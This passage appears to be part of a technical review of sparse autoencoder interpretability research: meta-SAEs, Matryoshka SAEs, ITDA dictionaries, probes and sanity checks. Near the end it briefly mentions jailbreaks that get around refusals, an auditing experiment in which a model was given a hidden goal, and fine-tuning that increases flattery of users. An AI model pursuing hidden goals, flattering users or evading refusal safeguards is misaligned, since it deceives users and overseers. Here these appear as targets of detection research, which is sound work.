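| Language | 6.8 | −4.3 | −1.3 |
| Continent | 2.4 | −1.3 | 1.2 |
| Currency | 3.8 | −0.9 | −1.8 |

After the edit, the model still places Tokyo in Japan and Asia, but gives its language as French and its currency as the euro. The edit moved language about three quarters as far as the full swap did, and currency slightly further than the full swap, but country and continent only about a third as far. So it changes language and currency more selectively than a weaker version of the full swap would. It still affects country, though, shrinking Japan's lead over France from 5.8 to 1.0.

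Another edit is harder to explain. Adding a meta-latent for the letters "-us" instead of the Romance-language one also changed Tokyo's country to France but left its continent as Asia. The researchers suggested that Paris is the only major capital with that ending, though they found this explanation unsatisfactory. It can't be right, since Paris ends in "-is". The label may be wrong, and the meta-latent may carry information about France that nobody noticed.

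Leask and his coauthors found the successful edits by trying every combination of the two cities' meta-latents, and they could not produce every combination of attributes. They considered only three cities and didn't check how the edits affected the rest of the model's behaviour. I consider this a promising demonstration, but weaker evidence than the matching test.

### Does the argument hold?

The argument against atomicity needs three premises:

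1. Many decoder directions are close to sums of a few shared directions.
2. The shared directions have meanings of their own.
3. Those meanings are parts of what the latent represents, and not just related to it.

A latent with some recognisable parts isn't atomic, even if the rest of it is unexplained. This answers the obvious objection to the first premise, that the meta-SAE leaves 45% of the variance unexplained. Bussmann and colleagues accept that the Einstein latent is more than the sum of its meta-latents, and say that the remainder could be something unique to Einstein or could divide further. The unexplained variance matters more for anyone who wants to replace latents with meta-latents, since they would lose a lot of information.

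A commenter on the post objected that one might be able to fit a smaller, lossy dictionary even to ideal units by ignoring rare ones. A co-author of the post replied that ideal units would have no structure relating them, so a meta-SAE would have nothing to find. The variance explained supports the reply. A meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents could copy 2,304 of the 49,152 directions and ignore the others, which would explain about 5% of the variance. Chance resemblances between random directions in 768 dimensions would add roughly another 5%. The meta-SAE actually explains 55%, far more than these two effects combined, so the latents share structure.

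The matching test supports the second premise, as do the city edits to a lesser degree. The premise doesn't hold for every meta-latent. The most common one was active on 2% of latents and had no clear meaning.

The third premise is the weakest. Two directions can overlap because one concept contains the other, or because the network places related concepts near each other. The post makes the same distinction using the philosophy of concepts. On a containment view, "German" is literally a part of "Einstein". On an inferential view, the two are separate concepts, and thinking of one disposes you to think of the other. The authors sympathise with the containment view but don't commit to it. Both views predict shared directions, so shared directions alone can't settle the question. The city edits are more direct evidence, since they changed some attributes much more than others, but there are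 too few of them to settle it either. The parts also may not have to be directions. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, denies that straight lines are the universal "atoms" of what networks represent. Something like calendar years lies along a curve, so it may be a mistake to ask which directions it is made of.

The post acknowledges that meta-latents may be compositions too, and that a meta-SAE as large as the original dictionary would learn the same latents again. It claims only that meta-latents are plausibly more atomic than latents, and says that stacking more meta-SAEs is unlikely to reach indivisible units. This limits what meta-SAEs can discover, but it doesn't help the case for canonical units, because a latent that can be divided isn't atomic, whether or not its parts can be divided again.

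So many latents in this SAE seem not to be atomic, because they share meaningful structure that indivisible units shouldn't share. The evidence for any particular list of their parts is much weaker.

### Matryoshka SAEs

If combinations come from the training objective, a different objective might prevent them. A Matryoshka SAE, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls, puts its latents in a fixed order and trains several nested dictionaries at once. The smallest contains only the first few latents, the next contains those and some more, and the largest contains all of them. Each has to reconstruct the input without help from later latents. With $\mathcal{M}$ as the set of nested dictionary sizes, the loss is

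$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\lVert \mathbf{x} - \Big(\mathbf{c} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i\Big) \Big\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The example of the coloured shapes shows why this should help. If the smallest dictionary has six latents and all of them represent combinations, three of the nine coloured shapes have no latent. Latents for the three colours and three shapes would cover all nine, so training should put those in the smallest dictionary. This protection depends on the dictionary sizes, because a smallest dictionary with nine latents could hold all nine combinations.

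Noa Nabeshima had independently published the same idea under the same name a week before *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, the December 2024 post in which Leask had a small part. Nabeshima and Bussmann then wrote the 2025 paper as joint first authors, with Adam Karvonen and Nanda as co-authors, and thanked Leask for his help.

That paper's main target is feature absorption, a close relative of composition. A latent for words starting with E may stop firing on "elephant" because the elephant latent's decoder direction already includes "starts with E". The general latent then has holes that are hard to spot. Bussmann and colleagues compared a Matryoshka SAE with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, each with 65,536 latents or close to it and 40 active on average:

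| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Absorption drops a lot for a small loss in reconstruction. With more active latents, both designs also did about the same small amount of damage to the language model's predictions. Matryoshka SAEs did considerably better on tests that remove a concept by switching off its latents. The other drawback is that training took about 50% longer with five nested dictionaries.

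The paper also measured composition directly with meta-SAEs. In a separate pair of SAEs with 36,864 latents, a meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK decoder directions and 42% in the Matryoshka ones. The 55% isn't comparable with the GPT-2 figure, because these meta-SAEs were a quarter the size of the dictionary they described and could reach 25% just by copying directions. Relative to that 25% baseline, the Matryoshka design removes a bit under half of the shared structure. Composition seems to be partly a product of the training objective, as the paper argues, but the Matryoshka design doesn't eliminate it.

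Later work found smaller practical gains. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), both designs scored about 0.77 when a classifier had to recognise a concept from a single latent. They were also close on RAVEL, a benchmark for changing one attribute of an entity without disturbing others. These SAEs averaged 200 to 800 active latents, making them much denser than the ones with 40, and the 2025 paper had found its advantage in this kind of classification mainly at low L0. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs, so uniqueness remains a problem.

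### Atomic for what purpose?

Whether "Einstein" should count as one unit may depend on what someone wants to explain. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) object that earlier researchers, including Leask and colleagues, require properties such as atomicity and completeness without first specifying what the features are for. Zhang and Wang call a unit atomic if it receives credit directly in an explanation and isn't broken down further. By this definition, "Einstein" can be atomic in an explanation of how a model answers questions about physicists, even if the latent's direction has parts.

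They derive five requirements for a dictionary: no duplicates, complete coverage, one meaning per latent, no latents that never fire, and few active latents per input. They require neither uniqueness nor indivisibility in Leask's sense. This seems a sensible definition for someone who wants usable explanations, but it addresses a different question from Leask's, because a dictionary could meet all five requirements without being the one true list.

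SAEs also have trouble meeting the easier standard. Zhang and Wang tested more than 600 SAEs and looked separately at dominant latents, which account for the largest share of total activation. A language model read a description of a latent and ranked three texts by how strongly they activated it. It got the order exactly right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest, compared with 17% for guessing. The gap was small on average, but it was 5.9 points for BatchTopK SAEs and 4.0 for Matryoshka SAEs, while Gated and JumpReLU SAEs showed no significant gap. Dominant latents were also more likely to have near-duplicates, meaning other latents whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with theirs.

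Some of these duplicates show a kind of composition that a meta-SAE would miss. In an SAE on Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They rarely fire together, yet their decoder directions have a similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations raised the probability of the same test word by a similar amount. Zhang and Wang use the term feature sharding for cases where several latents write nearly the same thing, each in its own context. The combination is in the encoder, which determines when each latent fires, but a meta-SAE decomposes only the decoder directions.

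## ITDA and the case for choosing tools by task

A dictionary can be useful without being canonical. Leask and colleagues advise anyone using SAEs to try several dictionary sizes on their task and keep the one that works best, but they offer no way to predict which size that will be.

### Does dictionary size matter for a task?

Their evidence comes from two tests on the GPT-2 SAEs. In the first, a simple classifier predicted a property of a text, such as its language or the sentiment of an Amazon review, from the activation of a single latent. If larger dictionaries came steadily closer to the model's true features, accuracy should have risen with dictionary size. Across eight datasets, accuracy followed no regular pattern as size increased, and the effect of size differed between datasets.

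The second test, on concept removal, involved training a classifier for each of several classes of text, switching off up to 50 of the latents that mattered most for one class, and checking whether only that class's classifier got worse. Scores tended to fall as the dictionary grew, but not at every step. Under the formula printed in the paper, a lower score would be better, so it is hard to tell whether larger dictionaries did better or worse.

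These results suggest that no single dictionary size is best for every task, but they don't suggest that choosing the right size brings large gains. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study of SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and found that dictionary size mattered little, while SAEs with a higher L0 did better. Their main classifiers combined 16 or 128 latents, which probably explains some of the difference from the results above. If a large dictionary splits a concept among several latents, the split will hurt a classifier that can use only one latent more than one that combines many.

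Trying several sizes also takes a lot of compute. The GPT-2 SAEs took between two and eight hours each to train, and GPT-2 Small is tiny by current standards. The largest Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B have almost 5 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the model itself.

### How ITDA works

In *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) propose a kind of dictionary that takes much less compute to build. Each entry is an activation that the language model produced on some token, rescaled to length 1, so there are no directions to train, and there is no encoder to train either. The paper calls these entries atoms, a standard term that doesn't imply they are indivisible.

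ITDA describes a new activation $\mathbf{x}$ with matching pursuit, an algorithm from 1993. It starts with a residual $\mathbf{r}$ equal to $\mathbf{x}$ and repeats three steps:

1. Take the dot product of $\mathbf{r}$ with every atom, and pick the atom $\mathbf{d}_j$ with the largest one, ignoring signs.
2. Use that dot product, $c = \mathbf{r} \cdot \mathbf{d}_j$, as the atom's coefficient.
3. Subtract $c\,\mathbf{d}_j$ from $\mathbf{r}$.

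The user decides how many rounds to run, which sets L0. Whatever remains in $\mathbf{r}$ at the end is the error.

ITDA builds its dictionary with the same procedure. It starts with some common activations and works through a training text, reconstructing each activation from the atoms already in the dictionary. If the squared error exceeds a threshold $\tau$, ITDA adds the activation as a new atom, labeled with the prompt and token it came from. The user chooses $\tau$, which determines the dictionary size.

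For example, suppose the dictionary contains the atoms (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the input is (1, 2), and matching pursuit runs for two rounds. The input's dot products with the atoms are 1 and 2.2, so the second atom gets a coefficient of 2.2, which leaves a residual of (−0.32, 0.24). The residual's dot products with the atoms are −0.32 and 0, so the first atom gets a coefficient of −0.32, which leaves (0, 0.24). The squared error is 0.24², or 0.0576. ITDA therefore adds the input to the dictionary, rescaled to about (0.45, 0.89), if the threshold is 0.05 but not if it is 0.1.

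One of these coefficients is negative, which can't happen in an SAE. The same atoms would reproduce the input exactly with coefficients of 2.5 and −0.5, but matching pursuit misses this solution because it doesn't go back to correct its first coefficient. Orthogonal matching pursuit, which recalculates every coefficient after choosing each atom, would find it, so the input wouldn't join the dictionary at any threshold. The paper's text describes the plain version, but its pseudocode for building the dictionary names the orthogonal one.

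### Cost and quality

The ITDA dictionaries needed about 1.2 million tokens, while the SAEs in the comparison had used hundreds of millions. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed put the training time at about 1% of an SAE's. Their GPT-2 figures show a smaller advantage: ITDA took an average of 8 minutes and SAEs took 2 to 8 hours, which makes ITDA 15 to 60 times faster. They also built dictionaries for the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on a consumer graphics card, when the largest model with open-source SAEs had 27 billion parameters. ITDA's speed advantage applies only to training, though, because matching pursuit compares an activation with the dictionary in every round, while an SAE's encoder does so once.

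To measure quality, they replaced a language model's activations with reconstructions and checked how well the model still predicted text. On two Pythia models, ITDA generally did better than ReLU SAEs, the older design with an L1 penalty, but worse than TopK SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B it did much worse than the available SAEs.

They judged that the same benchmarks would take too much compute to run on the large Llama models, so their evidence for those models consists of examples. The dictionary for the 70B model has 17,939 atoms, and they hand-picked three to discuss. One, labeled "surprising", responds to words about surprise and amazement. Another responds to offers of help, particularly with homework, but its label points to the word "a" in an advertisement for homework help. The label shows where the atom came from but not which aspect of that context it responds to.

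Complete descriptions are messier. The paper uses 40 atoms to describe one token from a medical abstract about repairing a kidney artery. The atoms with the largest coefficients come from other medical texts, but others come from a complaint about Python code and a sentence about an *Adventure Time* LEGO set.

### Comparing language models

The labels are more useful for comparing models. Two language models can represent the same information in different coordinates, so the decoder directions of their SAEs aren't directly comparable. But if both models read the same text, the labels in their ITDA dictionaries refer to the same prompts and tokens. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed therefore measure similarity with the Jaccard index, the number of labels that two dictionaries share divided by the number that appear in either:

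$$J = \frac{|D_0 \cap D_1|}{|D_0 \cup D_1|}$$

If two dictionaries have four atoms each and share three labels, there are five different labels in total, so $J$ is 3/5, or 0.6.

They tested this on five copies of GPT-2 Small and five of GPT-2 Medium, which differed in their random starting points. Given a layer in one copy, the method had to identify the same layer in another copy of the same size. The scores are the fraction of correct matches:

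| Method | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| SVCCA | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Linear CKA | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Relative representations | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| ITDA | 0.88 | 0.89 |

SVCCA and CKA are standard ways to compare two sets of activations. Relative representations, the method that inspired ITDA, describe each activation by its cosine similarity to a fixed set of randomly chosen examples. ITDA's advantage over this method is negligible on GPT-2 Small but substantial on GPT-2 Medium.

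The team also compared whole models by combining the dictionaries of all layers. The index was higher for models of the same size (0.56 to 0.59) than for a Small and a Medium (0.46 to 0.47). The team then built dictionaries at intervals during the training of three Pythia models. Those for the first two layers stopped changing in the last third of training, while those for later layers kept changing. This is consistent with earlier findings that early layers stabilize first.

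Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed hope such comparisons could reveal worrying changes after fine-tuning, such as more flattery of users, but they haven't tested this. They recommend ITDA where training SAEs would take too much compute, as with very large models or projects that need many dictionaries. They don't propose it as a general replacement for SAEs, because recent SAEs do better on reconstruction and interpretability tests.

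### Is an ITDA dictionary canonical?

ITDA always produces the same dictionary when given the same starting atoms and the same data in the same order. This removes one source of disagreement between dictionaries, the random seed used in training.

But the order of the data matters. In the toy example with a threshold of 0.05, suppose the inputs are (1, 2) and (0.9, 2). Whichever comes first joins the dictionary and reconstructs the other well enough that the other isn't added. Two runs on the same data in different orders can therefore produce different atoms. The authors suspect that data order could be very important. Dictionaries also differ between models of the same design. If two dictionaries are the same size, a Jaccard index of 0.56 means they share only about 72% of their labels.

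The dictionary's completeness depends on the threshold. Lowering the threshold produces a larger dictionary and a smaller error, but no threshold is clearly correct, just as no dictionary size is for SAEs.

There is no evidence that ITDA's atoms are indivisible, and there is good reason to doubt it. Each atom is a whole activation, containing everything the language model represents at that token. In the example of coloured shapes, ITDA could store only combinations. Even without storing a blue square, it could describe one as "blue circle" plus "red square" minus "red circle", with no atom for "blue" or "square". So ITDA can reconstruct activations well without finding any of the underlying parts.

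ITDA's search for coefficients may be more promising than its use of stored activations. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) also replace the encoder with a search on each input, but they learn the directions by training. They first tested the search on an ordinary ReLU SAE trained on artificial data with 3,072 known features. With the SAE's dictionary kept fixed, the search raised the correlation between its coefficients and the true ones from 0.833 to 0.975, so the encoder had been causing much of the error. When they used the search throughout training, they recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings. On real vision and language models, their dictionaries were 17.6% more consistent across seeds than the average of six SAE designs. Some of the seed dependence of SAEs seems to come from the encoder, and better methods could reduce it.

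### Probes as sums of activations

In *Probing by Analogy*, Leask and Al Moubayed apply the idea of stored activations to linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier with one direction, $\mathbf{w}$. Its dot product with an activation indicates whether a property is present, for example whether a statement is true. They rewrite this direction as a weighted sum of a few activations:

$$\mathbf{w} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{10} a_i\,\mathbf{x}_i$$

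As few as ten activations are enough to keep the probe's performance, so someone who wants to know what the probe detects can look at ten examples instead of a list of numbers.

This form also helps when a model changes. Suppose fine-tuning only rotates the space of activations. The old direction no longer lines up with the property, so the probe fails. But running the fine-tuned model on the same ten prompts produces rotated versions of the ten activations, and the same weighted sum gives a correctly rotated probe. Leask and Al Moubayed find that simple transformations like this partly explain why some probes work poorly after fine-tuning. In those cases, fine-tuning changed the structure of the model's representations less than other methods suggest. The ten activations don't have to be indivisible, or the only ten that would work, for this method to be useful.

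### How useful have SAEs been?

Probing is also a good test of whether SAEs help in practice. Kantamneni and colleagues reasoned that if latents correspond to concepts, a probe built from latents should work better when data is scarce or messy. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and compared SAE probes with five ordinary methods.

To keep the comparison fair, they tested whether having SAE probes available helps a practitioner. For each task, they used validation data to pick the best ordinary method, then picked again with SAE probes among the options, and compared the two choices on test data. With plentiful data, they picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. With scarce data or very uneven classes, they picked SAE probes on up to 40 tasks but saw no meaningful improvement. Logistic regression also did better on average than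 SAE probes when some training labels were wrong, and when the test data differed from the training data, for instance in language.

These results concern existing SAEs, and better ones might do more. The post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says that more ambitious work on SAEs is reasonable, but that this is different from thinking current SAEs are great.

Neel Nanda, a co-author of the probing study, has also become less enthusiastic about SAEs. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he called them "a fairly useful tool" that had received too much of the field's attention, and said people had wrongly taken him to mean that SAEs don't work. His team at Google DeepMind had tried to detect harmful requests in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Simple probes did far better than SAEs on new kinds of jailbreak. The SAE had several related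 latents, but none for harmful intent itself. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a broader move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards specific problems where progress can be measured.

Benchmark scores may not show whether an SAE has found real features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared trained SAEs with versions that could barely learn. Some had random decoder directions or random encoder vectors that never changed. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The restricted versions scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, while trained SAEs scored 0.90. The restricted versions also scored 0.69 against 0.72 on recognising a concept from one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL.

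This is less damning than it looks, because the closest results on RAVEL and on reconstruction came from the soft-frozen version, which isn't very random. Its latents had plenty of room to learn. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. With completely random decoder directions, the variance explained by a JumpReLU SAE fell from 85% to 58%, and BatchTopK's RAVEL score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.60.

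When the task was to recognise a concept from one latent, however, BatchTopK with random directions scored 0.70, the same as the trained SAE. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, a few will match almost any concept by chance. Leask and colleagues used this kind of test in their study of dictionary size, so the study's irregular results are weaker evidence. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs themselves.

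Their experiment on artificial data is more worrying. The data had 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, some much more common than others, and every SAE had the correct dictionary size and L0. TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs all explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones. Such results depend heavily on the setup, however. Choi and colleagues used 768 dimensions and equally common features, and found that ReLU and TopK SAEs recovered the features almost perfectly when there were 3,072 but did badly when there were 12,288. Nobody knows which setup is closer to a real language model.

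SAEs have done best where researchers didn't know what they were looking for. Nanda's favourite example is an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers gave a model a hidden goal and several teams competed to find it. Most teams eventually found it, but one with access to SAEs won easily. Its only member in New York finished before teammates on the Pacific coast had started work. Those teammates then competed as a separate team and did less well, so SAEs probably weren't the whole reason for the win.

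In his other, more systematic example, SAEs produced possible explanations for why people clicked on some newspaper headlines and not others. Working from the headlines and click data, they did this better, faster and more cheaply than established methods. Choi and colleagues cite recent work that uses SAEs to look for hidden biases in models and datasets, and for possible explanatory factors in scientific and medical data. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a paper in whose title Peng, Movva and colleagues recommend using SAEs "to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts".

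Discovery doesn't require a canonical dictionary, because researchers can get an idea from a latent and check it in other ways. It matters little if another training run would have led them to a different idea. A negative result is much less useful, because a model may have a hidden goal even if an auditor finds no latent for it, especially if the goal is rarely active and the SAE has learned mostly common features.
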